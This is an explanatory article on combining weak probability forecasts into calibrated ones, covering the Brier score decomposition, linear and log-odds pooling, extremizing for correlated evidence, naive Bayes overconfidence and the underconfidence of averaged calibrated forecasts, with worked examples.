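# Combining weak sources into calibrated probabilities: equal averaging, recalibration and learned weights

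## What does it mean for a combined probability to be calibrated?

Forecast combination merges several predictions of the same thing into one. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) trace the idea back at least to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to its actual weight. A large research literature followed a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. Much of it concerns predictions of quantities, which forecasters can later compare with the true values. Probabilities for yes-or-no questions are harder to check, because nobody observes the true probability, only whether the event happened.

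Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a meteorologist who must advise the governor of Florida on whether to evacuate Miami before a hurricane. Several weather models give very different probabilities of a direct hit. The meteorologist trusts them equally, but the governor wants one number. A source is anything that supplies information on the question, such as a weather model, a person or a piece of evidence. A blood test that raises the probability of a disease from 0.1% to 1% is a weak source because it leaves the question open.

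### Calibration, base rate and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives the example that, among all cases given a probability of about 0.80, the event should happen about 80% of the time. Calibration is therefore a property of many forecasts together, not of a single forecast. For combined probabilities, those are the forecasts produced by the combining rule, so about 75% of the questions to which the rule gave about 0.75 should turn out "yes". Even if each source is calibrated, the average of their forecasts generally is not.

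Calibration is useful in practice because it lets a user take the number at face value. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. If they knew the exact chance of rain, their best policy would be to carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. If they have only an imperfect but calibrated forecast, their best policy is still to carry it whenever the forecast is at least 10%.

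A made-up example shows what calibration leaves out. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, the base rate, or overall frequency of rain, is 30%. Ada forecasts 30% every day. Ben, who has a barometer, forecasts 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He forecasts 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. Carla gives the same forecasts as Ben, except that she says 90% when he says 60%.

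Ada and Ben disagree every day, but both are perfectly calibrated because each forecast matches how often it rains on the days it covers. Ada's 30% covers all days, while Ben's 60% covers only days when the barometer is low. Carla is overconfident because it rains on only 60% of the days when she forecasts a 90% chance.

Ada and Ben differ in sharpness, which is how far forecasts lie from the base rate. Ada always forecasts the base rate, while Ben's forecasts are 30 or 20 percentage points away from it. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. The condition matters because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the actual weather, so Carla could become sharper than Ben by exaggerating.

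### Scoring a record of forecasts

Judging the three forecasters takes a measure that responds to both properties. The usual one is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. (Some authors sum over both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

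The squaring matters because a simpler rule can reward dishonesty. Neyman imagines paying a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever weather occurred. If she believes in a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, she earns 0.54 on average by reporting those probabilities and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun. Under the Brier score, she does best by stating what she believes. The same is true of the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome and so penalizes confident errors without limit.

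In 1973 Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) needs only a few lines of algebra. Take all the occasions on which a forecaster stated the probability p, and let q be the fraction of them on which the event happened. The average score on those occasions is

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

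The term (p − q)² is the gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Averaged over the whole record, it gives the miscalibration. What remains, the average of q(1 − q), equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (q − b)², where b is the base rate. Hence:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome uncertainty.

Resolution, the average of (q − b)², measures how well the forecaster separates occasions when the event is likely from those when it is unlikely. Outcome uncertainty, b(1 − b), depends only on the events, so the forecaster cannot change it. For a calibrated forecaster, p equals q, so resolution equals the variance of the forecasts, which is a measure of their sharpness.

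Expected calibration error, popular in machine learning, is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The figures for the town are as follows.

| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score | Log score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.150 | 0.464 | 0 |
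| Carla | 0.036 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.186 | 0.589 | 0.12 |

Judged by calibration error alone, Ada ties with Ben and beats Carla. But Ada gives the town only what it could get from an almanac, and Carla has better Brier and log scores than Ada, although she exaggerates. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states that a forecast is useful when its resolution exceeds its miscalibration, because otherwise it scores no better than a constant forecast of the base rate. Carla meets this condition, with a resolution of 0.06 and a miscalibration of 0.036.

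Her fault is also easier to repair. Anyone with her record can replace each "90%" with 60%, which makes her forecasts the same as Ben's. This is recalibration, which passes forecasts through a fitted curve so that the probabilities match observed frequencies. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that miscalibration equals the improvement in Brier score from such a replacement, here 0.186 − 0.150 = 0.036. No curve can turn Ada's forecasts into Ben's, because she gives the same number every day.

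Pursuing calibration alone can make forecasts worse overall. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a recalibration method for image classifiers, which assign pictures to classes. The method sorts forecasts into bins and replaces every forecast in a bin with the event frequency observed there. On a test with ten classes, averaged over seven classifiers, it cut miscalibration to about a seventh. But the Brier score more than doubled, and the share of misclassified pictures rose from 4.9% to 11%. An earlier paper had judged the method by calibration error and found it the best of those compared. Resin got better overall results from a smoothed curve that only rises and keeps forecasts within a bin distinct.

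Calibration error is also hard to measure. When every forecast is a different number, an analyst has to group the forecasts into bins, and the choice of bins affects the measured error. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different results. Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If events given 71% happen 79% of the time, and equally many events given 79% happen 71% of the time, a bin from 70% to 80% shows no error. A small reported calibration error is therefore weak evidence unless a Brier or log score comes with it.

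### Evidence and opinions

Sources provide two kinds of input, and confusing them leads to arithmetic errors. The difference is easiest to see in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, 0.9 has 2.2, and 0.99 has 4.6. The scale is symmetric around 0.5, so 0.1 has −2.2. It also stretches the extremes, so moving from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.4 to the log odds, while moving from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.5.

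The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no". Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence, adds the logarithm of this ratio to the old log odds. In Neyman's example, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a positive test is ten times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. The starting probability, or prior, has log odds of −6.9. A positive test adds 2.3, which gives log odds of −4.6, or a probability of about 1%.

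A forecaster's probability already contains a prior. Suppose two doctors each start from 0.1%, each see a different positive test of this kind, and each report 1%. Adding their log odds gives −9.2, or one chance in ten thousand. This is a tenth of the rate in the general population, despite two positive tests, because the sum counts the rarity of the disease twice. The prior log odds should first be subtracted from each report, which leaves each doctor's evidence, a likelihood ratio of about ten. If the tests err independently, adding both doctors' evidence to a single prior gives about 9%. If the tests tend to err together, the right answer is lower.

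With a blood test, the prior and the likelihood ratio may be available separately. Human experts and language models usually report only the final probability, so the person combining the reports has to guess the prior and evidence behind each one. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) reviews two ways to handle this. A decision maker can treat each stated opinion as data and apply Bayes' rule, which requires a model of how experts' opinions relate to the truth and to one another. The simpler option is to average the stated probabilities.

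### The linear pool and the log-odds pool

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, with non-negative weights that sum to one. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) called it by far the most popular method. The log-odds pool, which many authors call the logarithmic pool, averages the log odds in the same way and converts the result back into a probability.

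With equal weights, the linear pool of three forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95 is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.95)/3 = 0.75. Averaging their log odds (0.405, 0.847 and 2.944) gives 1.399, which converts to a probability of 0.80.

The gap comes from the third forecast, because the log-odds scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. If that forecaster moves from 0.95 to 0.999, the linear pool barely changes and gives 0.77, while the log-odds pool jumps to 0.94. The larger response is desirable only if the forecaster has good grounds for the 0.999. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log odds and determines the log-odds pool whatever the other sources report, so users have to exclude or trim such forecasts.

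In Neyman's interpretation, if the forecasters share a prior, an equally weighted log-odds pool gives the probability a person would hold after seeing evidence as strong as the forecasters' evidence is on average. This makes sense when they have all read the same report, but the pooled probability seems too close to the prior when each has found something different.

*Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's notes for a forecasting course, shows that the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average, without any assumptions about the sources. If the event happens, the three forecasts above have a mean Brier score of 0.084, and the averaged forecast scores 0.063. If it does not, the figures are 0.584 and 0.563. In both cases the gain is 0.022, the variance of the three forecasts. So the more the forecasters disagree, the larger the expected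 gain from averaging over picking one at random. But this guarantee of accuracy does not make the average calibrated, and the best single forecaster may still score better.

### Relative weights and overall strength

Both pools need a weight for each source. The weights can be set equal in advance or learned from data, usually past forecasts with known outcomes. Giving the third forecaster half the weight and the other two a quarter each raises the linear pool from 0.75 to 0.80 and the log-odds pool from 0.80 to 0.86.

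There is something else to learn, which is how far the combined forecast should lie from the base rate. Neyman's generalized version of the log-odds pool drops the requirement that weights sum to one. Written so as to keep the two choices apart, it reads

combined log odds = L₀ + s × (w₁(L₁ − L₀) + … + wₘ(Lₘ − L₀)),

where L₀ is the log odds of the prior, in practice often the base rate, and L₁ to Lₘ are those of the m sources. The relative weights w₁ to wₘ sum to one and divide influence among the sources. The number s is the overall strength. At s = 1 the formula is the ordinary log-odds pool. A larger s extremizes, moving the forecast away from the base rate. With equal weights and s = m, the formula adds up the sources' evidence in full.

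For the three forecasts above, with equal weights and a base rate of 50%, raising s from 1 to 2 moves the combined probability from 0.80 to 0.94. With a base rate of 30%, the same change moves it to 0.97, because 0.80 is further from 30% than from 50%. Applying the same operation to plain probabilities can produce values above 1. Doubling the distance between 0.75 and a base rate of 0.5 already gives exactly 1, so starting from a higher probability or using a larger multiplier would exceed it.

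Strength and relative weights affect different parts of the Brier score. If every question has the same base rate, changing the strength applies the same increasing function to all the combined forecasts, which keeps their ranking the same. Resolution therefore stays the same, and only miscalibration can change. Carla needed this kind of correction. Machine-learning practitioners use a similar one called temperature scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as rescaling a model's log odds by a single number, fitted on held-out data. It doesn't change the model's classification accuracy.

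Changing the relative weights can reorder the questions. Suppose one source gives 0.8 and 0.6 on two questions, and another gives 0.5 and 0.75. Equal weights in the log-odds pool yield 0.67 and 0.68, which puts the second question ahead. Giving the first source three quarters of the weight yields 0.74 and 0.64, which puts the first question ahead. No value of s could have reversed the order. If the first source is better informed, the new order improves resolution, which recalibrating the old average could not have done.

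The two choices also require different amounts of data. Strength is one number however many sources there are, whereas m sources require m − 1 relative weights. The harm from errors in estimating these weights can exceed the benefit of using them. A forecaster can instead keep the weights equal and fit only the strength.

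## Should weak pieces of evidence be added up or averaged?

A bank asks five analysts whether a factory will close within the year. About half of such factories close, so the prior is 0.5. Each analyst examines one weak clue and reports a probability of 0.6. Averaging the reports gives 0.60, whether the bank averages probabilities or log odds. Adding up the evidence behind them gives 0.88. Averaging multiplies the mean log odds by an overall strength of 1, while adding multiplies it by 5. The right choice depends on how much the analysts' clues overlap, which the bank cannot tell from five identical numbers.

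### Independent clues

Suppose each clue is a warning sign found in 60% of factories that later close and in 40% of those that stay open. Its likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which moves a prior of 0.5 to 0.6. For n clues, Bayes' rule requires the likelihood ratio of the whole set:

P(e₁, …, eₙ | yes) / P(e₁, …, eₙ | no).

The clues are independent given the answer if, among factories that close, finding one sign makes the others neither more nor less likely, and the same is true among factories that stay open. Each joint probability is then a product of single probabilities, so the ratio is the product of the single likelihood ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

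posterior log odds = prior log odds + ln(LR₁) + … + ln(LRₙ).

Each of the five signs adds ln(1.5) = 0.405 to the log odds. The total is 2.03, which converts to a probability of 0.88. Counting factories gives the same result. Of 10,000 factories that close, 10,000 × 0.6⁵, or about 778, show all five signs. Of 10,000 that stay open, 10,000 × 0.4⁵, or about 102, do. So 88% of the factories with all five signs close.

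Signs that are independent given the answer will still tend to occur together across all factories, because factories that close have more of them. Adding goes wrong only if the signs are conditionally dependent, meaning they are still related among the factories that close, or among those that stay open.

### Repeated clues

Suppose all five analysts have read the same leaked memo and have nothing else to go on. Whenever one of them sees a warning sign, all of them do. That happens in 6,000 of the 10,000 closing factories and 4,000 of the others, so the correct probability of closure is 0.60. Adding would multiply the prior odds by 1.5 five times for a single memo. If three analysts have read the memo and the other two have each found a separate clue, the bank has three pieces of evidence, and the correct probability is 0.77.

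*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. A forecaster who sees it land heads should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters both report 2/3, the combined probability should be 2/3 if they watched the same toss, but 4/5 if they watched different tosses of the same coin. A rule that uses only the two reports therefore can't be right in both cases.

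### Partly overlapping clues

Real sources usually fall between these extremes. Wang and colleagues consider some dependence between forecasts "extremely likely", because forecasters tend to share data, methods and training. A simple model shows how much difference this dependence makes, and *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) and *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) derive the same result from it.

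Each analyst observes a signal x. It follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ if the answer is "yes" and −μ if it is "no", and with variance σ² in both cases. The log likelihood ratio of one signal is

−(x − μ)²/2σ² + (x + μ)²/2σ² = 2μx/σ².

Given the answer, any two signals have the same correlation r. Since the sources are equally strong and equally correlated, everything they reveal about the answer is contained in the mean signal x̄. The differences between signals have an expected value of zero whatever the answer, and they are independent of x̄, so they add no information. The mean is itself a normal signal centred on μ or −μ, with variance

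(1/n²) × (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

Replacing σ² with this variance in the formula for one signal gives the combined log likelihood ratio:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r) × 2μx̄/σ².

The second factor is the average of the individual log likelihood ratios. With a prior of 0.5, this average equals the mean log odds, so the combined log odds are the mean log odds times n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

The multiplier is n when r = 0, which amounts to adding the log odds, and 1 when r = 1, which amounts to averaging them. For the five analysts and r = 0.3, it is 5/2.2 = 2.27. The combined log odds are 2.27 × 0.405 = 0.92, a probability of about 0.72. The table shows the result for other correlations and more sources when every source reports 0.6.

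| Correlation given the answer | Multiplier for five sources | Five sources | Twenty sources | Limit for many sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.9997 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For any positive r, the multiplier n/(1 + (n − 1)r) cannot exceed 1/r, however many sources there are, because that inequality simplifies to r ≤ 1. Averaging more sources cancels the errors specific to each but leaves the error they share. At r = 0.3, going from five sources to twenty raises the combined probability only from 0.72 to 0.77.

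The multiplier is also the number of independent sources that would be worth as much as the group. Five sources with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.27 independent ones, and adding more sources with the same correlation can't raise the total above 3.33. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) made this comparison for sources that estimate quantities and found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

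Kahn tested the rules on simulated data, with up to ten forecasters and correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Adding did as well as the full model at a correlation of 0, but its log score worsened steeply as the correlation and the number of forecasters grew. A plain average of probabilities did much worse than the model at low correlations but about as well at 0.5. The result at 0.5 is unsurprising, since the formula gives ten sources with that correlation a multiplier of only 1.8.

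The limit of 1/r applies to someone who sees only the probabilities. Srinivasan and colleagues show that explanations can help. Suppose the five analysts have all read one memo, each also has a private clue, and the resulting correlation is 0.3. From the five probabilities alone, the bank can expect 2.27 times as much evidence as from one analyst. If the analysts explain their reasoning, the bank can count the memo once and add the private clues in full, for a total of 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 3.8 times as much. With such explanations, the total would keep growing without limit as more analysts were added. Explanations make no difference when the analysts' evidence doesn't overlap at all (r = 0) or overlaps completely (r = 1).

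Adding can even be too cautious. When medical tests tend to err together, their combined evidence is weaker than the full sum, but Neyman points out that two tests may instead detect different subtypes of a disease and so complement each other. In the Gaussian model, r is negative when sources' errors tend to offset each other. With r = −0.1, five reports of 0.6 justify a probability of 0.97.

The formula assumes that the sources are equally good, overlap equally and are individually calibrated. If they all overstate their evidence to the same degree, Kahn's version shrinks the multiplier to match. If they differ in quality or overlap, they need different weights. A forecaster with a record of past answers can also fit the multiplier without estimating r.

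### A prior other than 0.5

With any other prior, the multiplier replaces the overall strength s in the generalized log-odds pool, so it scales the distance from the prior log odds to the mean of the reported log odds.

Suppose 80% of such factories close. An analyst who reports a 0.6 probability that this one will close has then found evidence against closure. Five such reports lower the probability to 0.03 if they are independent, or to 0.30 if r = 0.3. If only 30% of such factories close, the same five reports are evidence for closure, and they raise the probability to 0.996 if they are independent, or to 0.88 if r = 0.3. Adding the reported log odds without correcting for the prior would give 0.88 in every case. Kahn finds this omission common in accounts of the adding rule.

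If nobody knows the prior, you can get it by averaging a calibrated source's past forecasts, because that average equals the base rate. Ben's rain forecasts, for example, average to the town's 30%. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) point out in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* that the prior is the only extra information the bank needs if the sources are independent given the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the sources overlap, the bank also needs an estimate of r.

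### Naive Bayes classifiers

Naive Bayes is a widely used machine-learning method that adds up evidence as if each piece were independent of the others. It estimates a likelihood ratio for each feature of a case, such as a word in an email or a laboratory value, and multiplies the prior odds by these ratios.

*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (Garcia, Noriega de la Colina et al., 2026) works through the calculation for one patient in a diabetes dataset. Each of eight measurements is classed as high or low. The patient's glucose is high, as it is in 65% of people with diabetes and 22% of those without, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.0. The other seven ratios are no larger, and one is below 1. All eight multiply to about 62, which raises the probability of diabetes from a prior of 35% to 97%.

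That would be right if the eight measurements were independent given the diagnosis. But some of them probably overlap, such as body mass index with skin thickness, and age with number of pregnancies. Garcia and colleagues checked the classifier's probabilities by estimating a calibration slope, the number by which its log odds should be multiplied. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means overconfidence. For diabetes it was 0.53, which on its own would reduce this patient's 97% to about 86%.

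The slope was 0.50 for a heart disease dataset and only 0.16 for breast cancer. The breast cancer data contain 30 measurements, including the radius, perimeter and area of the same cells, so naive Bayes counts size several times. With a slope of 0.16, a stated probability of 99% should be about 68%. Yet the classifier ranked these patients very well, giving a malignant case a higher probability than a benign one 98% of the time.

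Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, reported that naive Bayes performs surprisingly well in many domains where the features clearly depend on one another. Their earlier paper, *Beyond Independence* (1996), explained that a classification can be correct even when the probability behind it is badly wrong. Choosing between "yes" and "no" only requires knowing which side of 0.5 the probability is on, so the bank would predict closure at either 0.88 or 0.72. If the prior is 0.5 and all sources overlap equally, adding exaggerates the strength of the evidence but never changes its direction.

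When some sources overlap more than others, adding up their evidence can favor the wrong conclusion. Suppose three analysts have read the same memo, which points to closure, while two others have independent clues of the same strength that point the other way. Adding all five reports gives a probability of closure of 0.6, but the correct count is one clue against two, which gives 0.4. Adding gives the memo three times the weight it should have relative to the other clues. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) describes a similar failure in a task with three features, which naive Bayes could learn perfectly. When an exact copy of one feature was added, naive Bayes misclassified one of the eight possible cases, however many training examples it had.

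More features make the overconfidence worse. Bennett's *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* found that the probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer, even though the extra words often add no new information. In naive Bayes the evidence grows with every word, whereas in the Gaussian model the evidence from overlapping sources should level off at 1/r times the average.

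*Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (Nguyen and O'Connor, 2015) compared naive Bayes with logistic regression. Logistic regression also sums weighted features, but it fits all the weights together, so it can allow for overlap between features. Each method learned from 100,000 tweets to predict whether a tweet had contained a smiley emoticon, using only the words left after emoticons were removed. Naive Bayes was slightly better at classification, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 73.8% against 72.9%, but its calibration error was more than twice as large, at 0.105 against 0.041. Both methods gave probabilities that were too extreme.

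Only some machine-learning methods are overconfident. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten methods on eight problems. Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1, which they attribute to its assumption that features are independent, while boosted decision trees pushed theirs away from 0 and 1. Logistic regression was well calibrated without any correction.

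### Different inputs, shared mistakes

Giving each source different information removes one cause of dependence, but sources with separate inputs can still be wrong on the same cases because some cases are harder than others.

Suppose the five analysts never look at the same document. In half of all factories, the ordinary ones, each clue points the right way 80% of the time. In the other half, where a distant parent company makes the decision, local clues point the right way only 40% of the time. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart. Each analyst is right 60% of the time overall, and so reports 0.6 on seeing a warning sign. Of 10,000 factories that close, about 1,690 show all five signs. Of 10,000 that stay open, about 390 do, nearly all of them of the misleading kind. The right answer is therefore 0.81, where adding gives 0.88. (The correlation given the answer is 0.17, for which the Gaussian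 formula gives 0.77. With yes-or-no clues the formula is only an approximation.)

Even knowing that the inputs are uncorrelated is not enough to determine how to combine them. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* shows why with a constructed example. Two clues can each be high or low, and all four combinations are equally common. Each forecaster sees a different clue and reports 0.6 when it is high and 0.4 when it is low. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time when both clues are high, 50% when they differ and 30% when both are low. Both forecasters are then calibrated, and they would also be calibrated if the three frequencies were 90%, 30% and 50%, or 50%, 70% and 10%. The forecasts and the frequency of each pair are the same in all three cases, but when both forecasters say 0.6, the right answer is 0.7, 0.9 or 0.5,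 and only the outcomes can show which.

To estimate r, the bank needs past questions with known answers, and it should calculate the correlation separately for those that turned out "yes" and those that turned out "no". Pooling all the questions would overstate r, because sources that track the truth tend to agree with each other for that reason alone. In the Gaussian model with μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, sources that are independent given the answer have a correlation of 0.2 across all questions. If the bank put that figure into the formula, it would get 0.76 from the five reports instead of the correct 0.88.

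## Why is an average of calibrated forecasts too cautious?

The five analysts who each gave the factory a 0.6 chance of closing were all calibrated, but their average was too low unless they had all read the same memo. Ranjan and Gneiting proved that a linear pool, or weighted average, of calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated if it gives weight to at least two sources that sometimes disagree. This holds for any dependence between the sources. The pool also lacks sharpness, because its forecasts lie closer to the base rate than the information in them justifies.

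### An example with two specialists

Half of the supposed old masters that sellers bring to an auction house are genuine. Dora examines the paint and Emil examines the canvas. Each correctly classifies 80% of the genuine paintings and 80% of the forgeries, and their mistakes are independent given whether the painting is genuine. Each reports a probability of 0.8 that a painting is genuine after judging it genuine and 0.2 after judging it a forgery, so both are calibrated.

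Of 10,000 paintings, 5,000 are genuine. Dora and Emil both report 0.8 for 3,200 of the genuine paintings and 200 of the forgeries, so 94% of the paintings for which they both report 0.8 are genuine.

| Reports | Share of paintings | Share of these that are genuine | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.06 | 0.20 |

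No linear pool can reach 0.94, because every weighted average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8. Unequal weights change the forecast only when the two specialists disagree, and in those cases equal weights already give the right answer. Satopää points out in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that medians and trimmed means also stay between the smallest and the largest forecast. So does the ordinary log-odds pool, which gives 0.8 here too.

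Each specialist has a Brier score of 0.160. The average scores 0.131, and the best possible combination, which gives forecasts of 0.94, 0.50 and 0.06, scores 0.118. The average is thus more accurate than either specialist, even though only the specialists are calibrated. It sorts the paintings into three groups instead of two, which raises resolution from 0.090 to 0.132, while its miscalibration adds only 0.014 to its Brier score.

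The excess caution gets worse with more sources. Suppose the auction house could consult hundreds of specialists like these, whose mistakes are independent. For a genuine painting, about 80% of them would report 0.8 and the rest 0.2, so the average would be about 0.68. For a forgery, it would be about 0.32. Together, the reports make the answer practically certain, yet their average is closer to 0.5 than any single report.

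### A proof for any overlap

Averaging is too cautious even when the forecasters have no separate evidence to combine. The rain forecasters Ada and Ben are both calibrated, and Ben knows everything Ada knows. Ada always forecasts 30%, while Ben forecasts either 60% or 10%. It rains on 60% of the days when their average is 45%, and on 10% of the days when it is 20%. Averaging pulls Ben's forecasts toward 30% and worsens the Brier score from 0.150 to 0.165.

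A short proof covers both examples. Let y be the outcome (1 or 0) and b the base rate. Let p₁ to pₘ be calibrated forecasts, and let p be their weighted average, with positive weights w₁ to wₘ that sum to one. Each calibrated forecast averages to b over all questions, so p does too. Any miscalibration in p must therefore come from how far it moves from b.

The proof compares the pool's variance with its covariance with the outcome. For a calibrated forecast the two are equal. On the occasions when a source gives the probability pᵢ, the outcome averages pᵢ, so putting pᵢ in place of y leaves the covariance unchanged:

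cov(pᵢ, y) = cov(pᵢ, pᵢ) = var(pᵢ).

The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances, which gives

cov(p, y) = w₁var(p₁) + … + wₘvar(pₘ).

The variance of the pool is smaller than this. On any single question,

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − b)² = (p − b)² + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)²,

because the weighted deviations from p sum to zero and the cross term disappears. The last term measures how much the sources disagree on that question. Averaging over all questions, and writing D for the average disagreement, gives

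w₁var(p₁) + … + wₘvar(pₘ) = var(p) + D.

Hence cov(p, y) = var(p) + D. If the pool were calibrated, its covariance with the outcome would equal its variance, so D would have to be zero. But D is positive whenever sources with positive weight sometimes disagree, and the pool is then uncalibrated.

The equation also shows the direction of the error. A straight line fitted to the outcomes against the pool's forecasts has slope cov(p, y)/var(p) = 1 + D/var(p), which is more than 1, so the pool's forecasts are too close to the base rate. For Dora and Emil, D is 0.0288 and the variance of the average is 0.0612, so the slope is 1.47. A pooled forecast 0.30 above the base rate should be 0.44 above it, which gives the 0.94 in the table.

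The pool lacks sharpness because of the same slope. Recalibrating the pool would multiply the variance of its forecasts by at least the slope squared, making them sharper.

The slope describes the forecasts as a whole, so individual forecasts can still be too extreme. In the previous section's constructed example, the slope over all the questions is 2, but where two sources both report 0.6 and the correct probability is 0.5, their average of 0.6 is too high.

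Satopää (2015) shows that a weighted average is not consistent with any set of information about the outcome, even if the individual forecasts are. Someone who knew how the sources' forecasts relate to the outcome, and reasoned correctly from them, would therefore never adopt a weighted average as a general rule for combining them. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove a similar result but consider its practical relevance limited, because forecasters hardly ever use their information perfectly.

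### Disagreement as a measure of caution

The quantity D also determines how much accuracy averaging gains. Replacing b with y in the equation for a single question gives

(p − y)² = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)².

The squared error of the average equals the sources' mean squared error minus their disagreement. This generalizes the gain from averaging in Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's notes. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks that estimate a quantity, but economists had been using it since at least 1983.

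Dora and Emil disagree about 32% of the paintings. On those, each report is 0.3 from the average, so the disagreement is 0.3² = 0.09. The mean disagreement over all paintings is 0.32 × 0.09 = 0.0288. Subtracting this from the specialists' Brier score of 0.160 gives 0.1312, the Brier score of the average forecast.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) shows that disagreement also determines the pool's underconfidence. If p is the true probability of an event, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is called the implied score here. A calibrated source's actual score equals its implied score on average. A forecast is underconfident if it does better than its implied score, and overconfident if it does worse.

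Disagreement moves the pool's two scores in opposite directions. Its actual score is lower than the sources' average by D, as the identity shows. Its implied score is higher than theirs by D, because

p(1 − p) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)².

If the sources are calibrated, the pool's underconfidence is therefore exactly 2D. In the auction house, the average has an implied score of 0.16 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.1888 and an actual score of 0.1312. The difference is 0.0576, or twice 0.0288. (This is larger than the 0.014 that miscalibration adds to the Brier score, because it measures a different thing: the gap between implied and actual accuracy.)

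Krogh and Vedelsby stress that one can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. The auction house could calculate 0.0288 from the two specialists' reports before learning whether any of the paintings were genuine. If it trusted both specialists to be calibrated, it would also know how underconfident their average was.

Changing the weights cannot remove the underconfidence without losing accuracy. If the sources are equally accurate, the weights that produce the most disagreement give both the best Brier score and the most underconfidence. For Dora and Emil, those are equal weights. Giving Dora 90% of the weight would cut the underconfidence from 0.058 to 0.021 but worsen the Brier score from 0.131 to 0.150. Giving her all the weight would restore calibration but discard Emil's evidence.

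### Forecasts of quantities

Researchers found the same fault earlier in forecasts of quantities, where each source gives a probability distribution. If a source is calibrated, its 80% intervals, for example, contain the true value 80% of the time. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that combining calibrated distributions with a linear rule can only make calibration worse.

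Gneiting and Ranjan extended this to any number of sources and to yes-or-no questions, and showed that the pooled distribution is always too wide. Their proof uses the percentage of each forecast distribution that lies below the true value. For a calibrated source, these percentages are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The pool's percentage is the weighted average of the sources' percentages, and averaging numbers that differ brings them closer to the middle, so true values fall near the center of the pooled distribution too often.

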